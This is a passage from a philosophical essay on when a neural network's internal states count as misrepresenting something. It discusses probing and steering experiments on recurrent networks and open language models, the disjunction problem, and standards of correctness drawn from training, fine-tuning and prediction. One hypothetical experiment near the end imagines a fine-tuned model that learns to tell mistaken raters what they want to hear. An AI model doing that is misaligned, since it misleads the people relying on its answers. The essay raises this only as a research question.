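The Misrepresentation criterion requires only that a vector *could* be wrong, "at least in principle", whereas the test looks for a vector that *is* wrong. The criterion is much easier to meet, and how easy depends on what "could" means. A network with fixed weights and no randomness gives the same sentence the same vector every time. "Could be wrong" must then mean either that some input in the task gets a wrong vector, or that the vector for this input might have been different, for example because someone changed it.

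Under the second meaning, the criterion adds almost nothing to a successful editing experiment. Researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves, then changed its encoding of one square from white to black. The network's predictions followed the edited board, which no longer matched the game actually played. Any modify intervention that changes a correct reading to a false label, and changes the output as predicted, also shows that the later layers can use a false encoding.

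The same goes for the error that Geiger and colleagues plant in their algorithm for comparing pairs by making it treat two smiling faces as different. It shows that the algorithm can misrepresent, but it gives no reason to think that a network running the algorithm would make that mistake, or that the network's ordinary mistakes arise at that point in the algorithm. The Othello network's top prediction was an illegal move about once in ten thousand, and editing correct boards does not explain those rare failures. To explain them, an experimenter would have to start from the illegal moves, find a square that the network had encoded wrongly, and correct it.

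### Correcting a recurrent network

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment of this second kind that predates Harding's definition. The experiment used a recurrent network, a kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a running state forward, with two layers of 650 units. The test set had 41 English sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing the original words with random words of the same grammatical type. The network preferred the correct form of the verb in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

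They trained probes on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia to predict from the network's internal states whether the main verb was singular or plural. Averaged over the positions in the sentence, probes on the memory of the second layer were right 91% of the time when the network went on to choose the right verb and 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The difference was already there at the subject, before any misleading noun.

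In a further test, a noun of the opposite grammatical number came three words after the subject. On the sentences that the network got wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after that noun. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the states no longer contained information about number. But a probe that reads uninformative states should be right about half the time. Accuracy reliably below half means that the states tend to indicate the wrong number, which distinguishes misrepresentation from missing information. However, they selected these sentences because the network chose the wrong verb, which weakens the evidence for misrepresentation. A network that is about to choose the wrong verb will probably have states that resemble those for the wrong number.

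They then tried to correct the error where it arose. They stopped the network just after the subject, applied a probe to its hidden state and memory in each layer, and used the probe's gradient to move these states a small step towards the correct label. The network then read the rest of the sentence, starting from the altered states.

| Sentences | Correct verb before (%) | Correct verb after (%) |
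|---|---|---|
| Original (41) | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense (369) | 70.7 | 75.6 |

The percentages correspond to a net gain of about three original sentences and 18 nonsense ones. The correction reduced the network's errors on the 410 sentences from about 117 to about 96, a drop of less than a fifth.

The correction had the expected effect. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had scored "suggest" slightly above "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75, where higher is better). The correction left "suggests" almost unchanged at −5.69 but lowered "suggest" to −6.44, so it worked mainly by making the wrong form less likely. The effect also lasted. Probes later in the sentence read grammatical number more accurately than before, in some cases by a growing margin, as did probes on the network's gates, which the experimenters had not edited.

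This is good evidence of Use, but as evidence of misrepresentation it has the weakness described above, because they corrected every sentence and did not report separately on those where the probe had first read the wrong number. Some of the gain may come from strengthening readings that were right but faint. Harding counts methods like this one as approximations to a correct intervention that rely on a single probe. The procedure did not protect other properties. The only check for side effects found that the network's overall predictions hardly changed on a small set of sentences, and they did not compare the edits with random ones of the same size.

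### Errors of encoding and errors of readout

If correcting a state does not help, the fault may lie in what later layers do with it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what linear probes can read from six open models with the models' own answers. Each model came in two versions, a *base model* trained only to predict text and a *post-trained* model trained further to act as an assistant. One task was to judge whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The table shows the sensitivity (d′) of the probes and of the answers. A d′ of 0 is chance, a negative d′ means that true statements tend to score below false ones, and the highest possible d′ with the 748 pairs of statements is 4.54.

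| Model | Probe on base model | Answers of base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probe separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, yet four of the six gave poor answers. (The two Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable.) These errors seem to arise in reading out the models' states. On affirmative statements about varied facts, by contrast, OLMo 2's probe reached only 2.15 and its answers 1.79. Most of that shortfall was in the states themselves, because the model either encoded some facts wrongly or did not encode them, and post-training barely changed the answers.

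Laubrock also came close to running a correct intervention. He shifted the state at the position where the answer is formed, along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this moved the log-odds of the answers the right way by 1.07 and 0.36 nats, more than control directions did. In the base versions the effect was 0.09 and 0.14 nats, no more than that of the controls. Pushing the base models' states towards the right label did not improve the answers, so on Harding's definition those states did not misrepresent truth. Laubrock treats the steering results as a consistency check rather than independent evidence, because steering at the answer position largely reproduces the difference between the answers to true and false statements. The null result in the base models is also weak evidence, since even steering along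 the direction in which their own answers varied beat only some of the controls.

Laubrock trained a second probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. It seems to have tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". A researcher with only this probe would conclude that the models misrepresent negated statements, while one with only the perfect probe would conclude that the models represent them correctly but misread them. The right conclusion depends on which probe reads the representation more as the later layers do, and the steering results count against the perfect one.

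Harding's definitions cannot settle the matter in favour of misrepresentation, because her proxies have to be successful. A probe that reproduces a model's systematic mistakes will do badly on a task full of them, so it is excluded. The remaining probes read the property correctly, so they show no error in the model's states. The correct intervention therefore suits occasional errors in a system that mostly gets the property right. When a model makes the same mistake on a whole class of inputs, the result depends on whether that class makes up much of the task.

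The division between encoding and readout also depends on the layer. Laubrock copied states from the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus into the base versions. At layer 16 of 32, copying the states at the positions after the statement almost completely repaired the answers in both models, from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. At layer 12 in OLMo 2, replacing only the states at the statement itself recovered 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the better encoding. In Apertus, the same replacement never recovered more than 23%, while states from the positions after the statement recovered 96% by layer 10.

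So OLMo 2's mistake is an error of readout if we divide the model at the final position, where a probe can decode the truth, and largely an error of encoding if we divide it at the statement in layer 12. Both descriptions can be correct, because one layer's readout is the next layer's encoding. The replacement is also much cruder than a correct intervention, because it swaps in everything that fine-tuning changed about the state, including whatever helps the model answer in the requested format. Some of Laubrock's hybrid models performed better or worse than both of the models they combined. The replacement shows where the better states are, but not that they differ only in having a corrected truth value.

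Readout errors can also come from a cue that holds for only some inputs. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, each about whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. On new news texts, the sensitivity of the model's answers rose to 4.28, from −0.30 without these judgments. On short chat messages it fell to −0.58, although probes could still tell human from AI messages about as well as before. The answers to individual chats followed the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This probe ranks chats the wrong way round, because what marks AI writing in news often marks human writing in chats. Harding lists a shift in the inputs as one source of misrepresentation, in which the upstream layers work as before but the state is wrong. Here, the state that the model reads as "AI-written" is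 a good guide for news but not for chats.

### When correcting an error makes things worse

Harding says that processing an input as though it had the wrong label will "typically – though not always" make the output worse. The exceptions are a problem for a test that looks for misrepresentation by checking whether correcting a representation improves the output. Suppose that BERT accepts "The man danced waltzes across the room", but represents "danced" as a participle and "waltzes" as the main verb, on the pattern of "The man invited waltzes across the room". It has misrepresented two words but reached the right verdict. If an experimenter corrects only "waltzes", BERT's parse no longer has a main verb, and BERT should reject the sentence. Because the correction made the output worse, the test would count the mistaken representation as correct.

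Correcting both words does not reveal the errors either, because the verdict was already right. The order of corrections also matters, for example in the algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects. Suppose both pairs match, so the right answer is "yes", but the network wrongly encodes each pair as a mismatch. The two encodings agree, so the answer is still "yes". Correcting only the second encoding changes the answer to "no", so the test finds no error there. But if the experimenter corrects the first encoding beforehand, the answer is already "no", and correcting the second restores "yes", so the test does find the error.

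One way round this is to look beyond the final output. Reading "waltzes" as a main verb should affect not only the grammaticality judgement but also, for instance, which word later layers treat as the object of "danced" and what BERT would predict for a hidden neighbouring word. Two errors that cancel in one of these effects are unlikely to cancel in all of them. An experimenter can also set the states suspected of compensating to their true values before testing the one in question, but this requires a hypothesis about how the states combine.

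Conversely, an improvement does not prove that the original state was wrong. If a later layer is biased towards rejecting sentences, exaggerating the "noun" reading might offset the bias and improve the output even if BERT had represented the word correctly. Comparing the edited vector with vectors for nouns that BERT handles well would help, because a real correction should bring "waltzes" into their normal range, while overcompensation would push it beyond that range.

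### Error, or a stranger algorithm

Even when a correction works cleanly, someone could deny that there was an error. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost implements the algorithm for comparing pairs. For one pair of objects that differ, it enters the state it normally enters when they are the same, and so gives the wrong answer. The network seems to misrepresent this pair, but it perfectly implements a second algorithm, identical to the first except that it treats this pair as the same. On that description, the network's state is correct.

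By their own theory of implementation, the network strictly implements the stranger algorithm. They offer two reasons for preferring the simpler one. If the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the network is moving towards the simple algorithm as an ideal. Simpler algorithms may also be generally better for predicting what a system will do. They conclude that intermediate states, whose content comes largely from their causal role, can misrepresent, it seems, only if some algorithms are given priority over others that match the network more accurately.

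The correct intervention cannot show which of the two descriptions is right. To run it, the experimenter must already have chosen "same or different" as the property and labelled the odd pair "different". Moving the state to that label then improves the answer. A defender of the stranger algorithm predicts the same result, but says that the experimenter forced a correct state to a wrong value, which happened to produce the answer the experimenter wanted.

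When a single pair is odd, the simple algorithm plus an occasional mistake is the better explanation, because the stranger algorithm needs a special clause for that pair. But simplicity does not favour a diagnosis of error for the base version of Apertus. If its states represent the truth of statements, they are systematically wrong about negated ones. If they represent whether a city and a country belong together, they may be right nearly every time, and the fault is that the model uses this information to answer a question about truth. The second description is just as simple, and it predicts the reversed answers, whereas the first only allows for them. Laubrock did not test whether the answers follow this property statement by statement, which would be the obvious next experiment.

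### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his own conditions for representation. He requires only that a state carry information about a feature, that the information be exploitable, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He argues against the idea, shared by Harding and Shea, that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure.

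Yetman gives two counterexamples. In one, a driver has an accurate map of Toronto but lines up its compass rose the wrong way round, so she turns right only half the times she should and reliably fails. In the other, the map shows only the highways correctly, but a driver who keeps to them does as well as someone with a perfect map. Since an accurate map can lead to failure and a mostly inaccurate one to success, he concludes that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, and that a list of criteria for representation need not mention misrepresentation. He adds that knowledge cannot be false, and that nobody would deny on that basis that it is a representational state.

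He is right that accuracy explains nothing without an account of how the system uses the state. But Harding calls misrepresentation only one source of failure, and accuracy is part of the explanation in both examples. The first driver gets lost because the map is right and she reads it backwards. If the printer had also put north at the bottom, her mistake with the compass would have cancelled the printer's. We can predict from the map's errors that the second driver will run into trouble as soon as she leaves the highway.

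Both examples describe representations that could be wrong. The highway map is wrong about most of the city, and a printer could have made the good map wrong too. Harding's criterion requires only this possibility, so a counterexample would have to be a state that represents something and could not be mistaken about it. Knowledge is not a counterexample. A person who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false if the rain had stopped without her noticing. Calling the belief knowledge implies that it is true, but Harding's criterion is about whether the underlying state could be wrong.

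Besides any role it has in explaining failure, the possibility of error helps to determine what a state represents. One brain area responds to an electrical socket as it would to a face. Baker and colleagues point out that if only the information it carries matters, the area represents "a face or something like a face" and is never wrong. It represents faces only if we can say that its response to the socket is a mistake. Yetman's information condition has the same gap, since a state that reads "singular" for every plural subject and "plural" for every singular one carries as much information about number as an accurate state. Yetman closes the gap by requiring the system to exploit the state in a way relevant to its content, but this presupposes a content by which some uses and readings count as wrong.

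The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Yetman offers his conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. If every state that meets them can also be wrong, there is no need to list misrepresentation as a separate condition. This seems nearly true for the weak criterion, since the edits that show a system using a state usually also show that it can be misled. A system should not have to meet more than the weak criterion to count as representing something. The base version of Qwen3 ranked every true negated statement above its false partner, so it made no errors on that task for an intervention to correct, but that is no reason to deny that it represents truth.

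## What makes an internal state wrong

A correct intervention moves a vector's reading towards the true label, so someone has to decide which label is true. Philosophers have long argued about this kind of question using the example of a woman who looks out of her window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The brain state that normally responds to horses has responded to a cow, so we would call it wrong. But if a state means whatever reliably causes it, and cows seen at night reliably cause this one, then it means "horse or cow at night". There is a cow outside at night, so the state is right. Every source of mistakes adds another "or" to what the state means, so the state is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

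### Why correlation hides mistakes

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (Wentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, raises this problem for methods of interpreting neural networks. Its example is a network that cleans up noisy pictures. The network receives a picture of a cow at night, its vector for horses becomes active, and it produces a picture of a horse. The vector stands for horses, and the network has made a mistake. But researchers looking for a vector that is active if and only if a horse is present would reject this one, or decide that it stands for a mixture of things.

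Suppose that 1,000 pictures show 500 horses and 500 cows, that 20 of the cows are shown at night, and that the vector is active for every horse and for those 20 cows. Its mutual information with "horse" is 0.88 bits. With "horse or cow at night" it is 1.00 bits, the maximum for any property. A researcher who looks for the property with the highest mutual information will therefore choose one by which the vector is never wrong.

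Landau and Keren make a similar point about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models grow, they come to organise their inputs alike because they approximate one underlying reality. Agreement between models does not determine what their states are about. For example, two networks can agree perfectly while both mistake cows at night for horses.

An obvious remedy is to require only that a state be positively correlated with its content. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that "it is obvious that misrepresentation is possible" under this requirement. In the example, the vector is positively correlated with horses, so it can represent horses and be wrong about the 20 cows. But it is also positively correlated with the disjunction, so something else has to determine which of the two it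 represents. Sober and colleagues appeal to natural selection, and identify circumstances in which it favours the simpler content.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, turns this into a dilemma for Dretske, whose theory says that a state represents what learning recruited it to indicate. If indication requires perfect correlation during learning, the content is definite, but mistakes can only occur afterwards, in a new environment. Real learners make mistakes throughout learning, as do language models, which never predict their training text perfectly. If indication requires only a weaker correlation, mistakes are possible during learning, but the content is no longer definite. For example, the state that makes a bird snap at a fly correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks.

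One could assign internal states more modest contents. A commenter on the dialogue suggests that the researcher's list of labels was too short, and that "looks like a horse" would have fitted every activation. Buckner accepts these contents for simple detectors, such as edge-detecting cells in early vision. But such contents rule out nearly all error instead of explaining it, and they fit badly with systems that can find out they were wrong.

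### Labels that the experimenter chooses

Petersen notes that when an image classifier labels a raccoon a cat, we call it a mistake because we wanted it to pick out cats. He compares this to a false statement in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through its readers. Harding's stipulated task provides a standard of this kind, which suits her purpose well. If a wildlife camera keeps reporting horses that turn out to be cows, its owners want to know why, and "horse" is the right label for that investigation regardless of the network's history.

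A second experimenter, however, could label the same vector "horse or cow at night" and reach the opposite verdict, and nothing in the network would show that either was mistaken. Some philosophers think a standard of error that depends on the experimenter's label is not enough for representation in the full sense. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, reserves that term for states whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgment.

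Four other standards look for the answer in the network, its training or its future. They disagree both about the cow at night and about a falsehood that many people repeat:

| Standard | A state is wrong if | Active for a cow at night | Treats a popular falsehood as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter's labels | its reading differs from the assigned label | wrong if the label is "horse" | wrong if the labels follow the facts |
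| Pretraining objective | it makes the model predict text worse | wrong if the text goes on to describe a cow | right wherever the text repeats the falsehood |
| Selection of a component | it departs from what training favoured in that component | depends on whether training ever penalised it | depends on why the component helped |
| Fine-tuning | it leads to answers that the raters mark down | wrong if the raters notice | wrong only if the raters know better |
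| Self-correction | the system would revise it after finding its errors | wrong if the system can find out | wrong if the system can find out |

### Mistakes as bad predictions

Several replies to Wentworth and Petersen argue that error can be explained without appealing to purposes. One commenter says that taking a cow for a horse is a mistake exactly when it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal confidence, her state may just mean "horse or cow at night". If she confidently expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, she was wrong regardless of anyone's labels.

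The same applies to text. Suppose a story contains the sentence "A large animal stood in the dark field", and a model with its horse vector active gives 90% to "neighed" and 5% to "mooed" as the sound the animal made. If the vector meant "horse or cow at night", we would expect probabilities closer to 50% and 45%. If the story continues with "mooed", the first forecast has a loss of 4.3 bits and the second a loss of 1.2 bits. An experimenter can therefore use the model's predictions to learn whether its later layers treat the vector as "horse" or as "horse or cow at night", and can measure how much a mistake adds to the loss, without labelling any animals.

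One surprise does not prove a mistake, though. If animals in such stories neigh nine times out of ten, a model that gives "neighed" a 90% probability is predicting as well as it can, even when the animal turns out to be a cow. The experimenter needs a class of inputs on which the active vector reliably makes predictions worse. The test also depends on the facts appearing later in the text. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse will eventually see its horns, but a text that repeats a common myth may never contradict it.

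### When people write something false

Suppose that 70% of the texts that ask "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" answer "Yes" and the other 30% correctly answer "No". A model that assigns "Yes" a probability of 70% has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A model that assigns it only 10%, because the claim is false, has an expected loss of 2.37 bits. The pretraining objective therefore penalizes the better-informed answer more. Petersen makes this point when he says that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" is, by its own standards, doing a good job of predicting text.

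A state inside the model can still be wrong. Suppose two models both give "Yes" a probability of 70%. The first has one state recording that the wall is not visible from the Moon and another recording that most people say it is, and it uses the second state to answer the question. The second model has only a state recording that the wall is visible, and uses it everywhere. If both are then given a careful writer's story in which an astronaut on the Moon looks for the wall, the first model predicts that she won't see it and the second predicts that she will. The second model's state raises its loss on texts like this, so it is wrong even by the pretraining objective. An experimenter could test for such a state by editing a candidate and checking whether predictions change for both careful and careless writers.

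Predicting a false sentence is therefore not in itself an error. Whether the prediction reflects an error depends on how the model handles the many texts in which the facts matter. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that because tracking truth is useful in so many contexts, we should take seriously the possibility that models represent whether sentences are true. But if every text repeated the myth, pretraining would not reward the model for distinguishing "visible" from "said to be visible".

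Other philosophers conclude that a pretrained model's subject matter is text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) allows that such a model's states may represent things, but argues that they are not beliefs because truth is not part of their standard of correctness. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. These views fit the 70% forecast well, but they fit the astronaut story less well, because there a state helps to predict the text by matching the facts.

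For many properties, the choice of standard hardly matters. Whether the subject of a sentence is plural is a fact about the text, so it will nearly always count as an error for BERT to treat "man" as plural, whether we judge by the pretraining objective, a linguist's labels or the model's later predictions. The same holds for characters that exist only in what people say. One commenter on the dialogue notes that calling Santa Claus a green creature that hates fun is wrong because it leads to bad predictions about what other people will say of him. The standards give different answers for claims about the world that people often get wrong.

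### What a single part was selected for

The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals with hearts survived, and a heart that stops fails to perform that function. Wentworth and Petersen propose that a vector might similarly have the function of marking horses because training optimised it for that, even if it sometimes responds to cows. On this view, researchers would have to study what training favoured to find out what a vector represents. Wentworth adds that this theory may not be right but at least addresses the problem, unlike methods based on correlation.

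Several commenters doubt that training selects single parts at all. One argues that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a jumble of things, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the legs of tarantulas, as long as it had many such components and combined them well. A small example shows what training does to such a component. Let h₁ be 1 for horses and night cows, let h₂ be 1 for horses and submarines, and let both be 0 otherwise. The network's output is h₁h₂, which is 1 only for horses. If the target y is 1 for horses and 0 for everything else, and the loss is (h₁h₂ − y)², then the loss changes with h₁ at the rate

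2(h₁h₂ − y)h₂.

If h₁ falls to 0.9 on a horse, the rate is −0.2, and training raises h₁ again. If h₁ rises to 0.1 on a submarine, the rate is 0.2, and training lowers it. On a night cow h₂ is 0, so the rate is 0 whatever the value of h₁. Training therefore favours a component that is active for horses and inactive for submarines, but it favours no particular response to night cows. If the function of h₁ is what training favoured, its response to a night cow is neither correct nor incorrect.

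The same gap appears when the training data contain no cows at night. A defender of Millikan's approach would reply that the component was useful because it responded to horses, not night cows, just as the heart is useful because it pumps blood. But another commenter argues that the response to this particular cow arose in the same way as the response to any new horse, as a side effect of useful responses to other animals. The reply works only if "horse" summarises the past successes better than "horse or cow at night", which fits them equally well. "Horse" is simpler, but if we choose it for that reason, part of the standard comes from whoever does the summarising.

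### Fine-tuning and the beliefs of raters

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that fine-tuning can make some language models' internal states represent things in the world. Fine-tuning is the further training that developers usually do after pretraining, often with people rating the model's answers. For a state to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, and training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The information can reach the model through a long causal chain. Text carries information about the world because people write about what they see and do, and we too know about quarks and ancient cities only through instruments and other people's reports. Fine-tuning can meet the second requirement. If raters reward accurate answers, success depends on how things are, and states survive training because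 they help the model get things right.

They defend the idea against the objection that a language model only predicts the next word. Suppose that implants recorded everything that millions of people ever saw, heard and did, and engineers trained a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would learn rich links between words, sights and movements, but it would still be trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and it would have no more direct access to the world than a language model has. So adding images or a body would not by itself settle what a network's states are about.

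*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also argues that pretraining stabilises a tendency to produce probable continuations, whereas fine-tuning on human ratings selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. A fine-tuned model can therefore acquire tasks that include tracking the truth.

Critics reply that raters reward outputs they agree with. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the states of pretrained models represent statistics of which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from the case of organisms that had to feed and flee, whereas language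 models get their connection to the world from the people who rate them. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter the texts and ratings at will, so nothing guarantees that the model's states keep any relation to the world.

If raters judge 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 50, a state that follows the facts earns a good rating 950 times, while a state that follows the raters' beliefs earns one every time. When the mistakes form a pattern, such as a shared myth, the model can learn it, and training will favour the raters' beliefs over the facts. But no state can predict careless slips on new questions, so if the mistakes are of that kind, the facts are the best available explanation of the ratings. The 2026 paper's conclusion is therefore convincing for shared misconceptions, but much less convincing for ordinary facts such as which city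 is in which country.

It is weakest where no person judges the answer. When a program runs the model's code and rewards the model if the result is correct, nobody's opinion of the code affects the reward, although someone did choose the tests. In a later summary of their view, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that even predicting text may be enough in formal domains such as board games. A state that tracks the board position helps predict the next legal move, and the rules determine which moves are legal. Othello-GPT fits, because edits to its encoded board changed its predictions as the rules require.

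Another problem with using fine-tuning as a standard is that raters see only the model's answers, not its internal states. In Laubrock's experiments, fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, but in Apertus it mostly improved the states at later positions. If ratings select whatever produces good answers, fine-tuning may leave an earlier state unchanged and only change how later layers use it. To use fine-tuning as the standard for a particular vector, an experimenter has to show that fine-tuning acted on that vector.

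The 2026 paper holds that a system can have at least one ability that bears on the world, understanding, without having states directed at the world. Its conclusion is therefore not meant as a judgment about competence. If that is right, we can explain a model's good answers without assuming that its states have contents about the world, but it becomes harder to say in what sense a state behind a bad answer is false.

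### Standards in the system's own future

Buckner bases what a representation is about on the system's future learning instead of its past. On his theory, a representation is about whatever it tends to track more closely as the system learns from its own prediction errors. The woman at the window goes outside, sees horns, and in time learns to tell cows from horses in the dark. Because her state comes to track horses more closely, the theory says it was about horses all along and its response to the cow was a mistake. A commenter on the dialogue reached a similar view, but was willing to call the state a detector of horses or night cows if nothing would ever select against the response to cows.

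The standard then belongs to the system, as Wu asks. But Buckner designed the theory for whole agents that keep learning, and a released language model usually has fixed weights. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes having content from being able to detect and repair new errors. A model may carry the effects of corrections that people made to their texts before its training, but once its weights are fixed, no new discrepancy can affect its output unless it works with other tools. When it writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the function, a new error affects what it produces. The correction changes the text the model reads, and so its activations on the next pass, but not its weights, so a state that misled the model will mislead it again in the next conversation.

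If we imagine a fixed model learning again, the content of its states would depend on which training we imagine. More pretraining would move its state about the Great Wall towards what people write, while accurate feedback would move it towards the facts.

Corrections inside a single pass through the network would be easier to test. A later layer might lower the reading for "horse" after the text mentions horns, which would suggest that the network is correcting its own error. The experimenter would have to show that the reading drops mainly when it is wrong, since in many models each layer partly reverses what the previous one added, whether or not it was wrong.

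### Same weights, different pasts

Probes, erasures, edits and swaps all work on the activations of a trained network whose weights stay fixed, so for given inputs and labels the results depend only on the weights. Two networks with the same weights therefore pass and fail the same tests, but if teleosemantics is right, their internal states could still have different contents.

Suppose engineers trained one network to separate horses from all cows, but it never learned to handle cows at night. They trained a second network to group horses with cows at night, and it succeeded. By chance, both networks have the same weights. When a cow at night activates the same vector in both, the first network misrepresents it as a horse, and the second correctly represents it as a horse or a cow at night. No measurement of the activations can distinguish the two cases.

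This need not rely on chance. Copy the first network and train the copy on the first network's own outputs. Let p(y) be the probability that the original gives to label y, and q(y) the probability that the copy gives. The loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

−Σ (p(y)/q(y)) ∇q(y).

At the start q equals p, so the gradient is −Σ ∇q(y). This sum is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1, so training leaves the weights exactly as they were. But the copy now has a history in which the target for a night cow was "horse". If its activations had drifted, training would have tended to restore the old outputs, much as selection keeps hearts from deteriorating. Anyone who counts this as selection has to accept that the content of the vector changed although nothing in the network did, while anyone who doesn't needs a rule for how much a training process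 must change a network before it gives a state a function.

In Donald Davidson's older version of the puzzle, lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact duplicate of a man, with no evolutionary past and no history of learning. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that this Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that he acquires them once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. This is a sensible reply for a creature that keeps learning, but a network with fixed weights would acquire settled contents only after further training, unless learning from the prompt counts. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that models may gain functions directed at the world while they work through a prompt. Harding finds it unclear whether such learning stabilises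 anything in Shea's sense. She also notes that a kind of selection acts on whole populations of models, because less successful ones soon fall out of use. On that view, even an accidental network could acquire a relevant history if people kept it because it worked.

Dretske's theory provides a different defence, which separates the cause that triggers a behaviour from the cause that structured the system so that the trigger has this effect. The active vector triggers the answer "horse" in both networks. Their histories explain why the vector leads to that answer, and content is part of this historical explanation. On this view, content does not help to predict what either network will do next, since both respond identically to every input, but it does help to explain why the first network's designers got something other than what they trained it for.

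One can also deny that the twins' contents differ. If content depends on causal role, or on the predictions that follow from a state, the twins share their contents because they share their weights. Buckner's view also implies this, as long as both networks go on to learn in the same way. Experiments on fixed networks can then still investigate content, but the standard of correctness must come from something other than the networks' history. Prediction errors can provide that standard for the cow, because its horns will eventually be revealed, but not for a myth that no text contradicts.

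Models with identical weights but different training histories are rare in practice. Copies of a model have the same weights because they come from the same training, and developers can often say what that training was. The argument matters because it shows that evidence about training is missing. Anyone who says that a vector is wrong by the standard of its training has to study how the model was trained.

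### Experiments on training itself

A commenter on the dialogue proposes small models whose incentives favor imperfect detectors. Suppose a network receives a blurred signal and has to raise an alarm for horses, with a penalty of 9 points for missing a horse and 1 point for a false alarm. If the probability of a horse given the signal is p, the average penalty is 9p for staying silent and 1 − p for raising the alarm, so the network should raise the alarm when p is above 0.1. On signals with p = 0.2, a well-trained detector always responds, even though there is no horse four times out of five. If the penalties are reversed, it responds only when p is above 0.9.

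A correlational method would probably describe the first detector as responding to anything that might be a horse, and the second as responding to unmistakable horses. Teleosemantics can assign both detectors the content "horse". *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on the theory, explains the reasoning with monkeys that give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees, and the call is true if that response suits the circumstances. A call set off by a shadow is therefore false, however often shadows cause one. Raising the alarm in the toy network is likewise useful only if there is a horse.

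The experimenter sets the penalties for errors and knows which signals came from horses, so such networks could be used to test whether a method for interpreting models can distinguish what a detector represents from how readily it tolerates mistakes. They would not settle the philosophical question, because one could still say that the first detector represents "at least a 10% chance of a horse" and is always right. But they would show why training history matters. A network trained with equal penalties for both kinds of error might respond at p = 0.2 merely because its training stopped too early. Its response would then fall short of what its training favoured, whereas the first network's training favoured responding at that probability.

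For language models, an experimenter could vary who gives the ratings. She could fine-tune two copies of one model on answers about geology, the first with accurate ratings and the second with ratings from people who believe that continents never move. She would then train a truth probe on unrelated subjects and apply it to both copies. If fine-tuning makes the model's states represent human beliefs instead of facts, the probe's reading for "Continents move" should fall in the second copy, and editing the state to raise the reading again should restore the true answer. If the reading stays high while the answer changes, the second copy has learned what its raters want to hear, and its state about the continents is still right.

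## Structural correspondence: a theory that needs different tests

The experiments described so far decode a label such as "singular" or "true" from one activation vector at a time. According to structural theories, content depends instead on relations among vectors, as a map's content depends on the distances between its dots.

Let f assign to each vector the thing it stands for, let R be a relation among vectors, and let R′ be a relation among the things. The assignment preserves structure if, for any two vectors x₁ and x₂,

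R(x₁, x₂) if and only if R′(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

On a map, R could be "less than two centimetres apart" and R′ "less than two kilometres apart". Several vectors may stand for the same thing, which matters for language models because they compute a different vector for "Monday" in every sentence. R and R′ can also be different kinds of relation. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active at one location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so joint activity corresponds to nearness.

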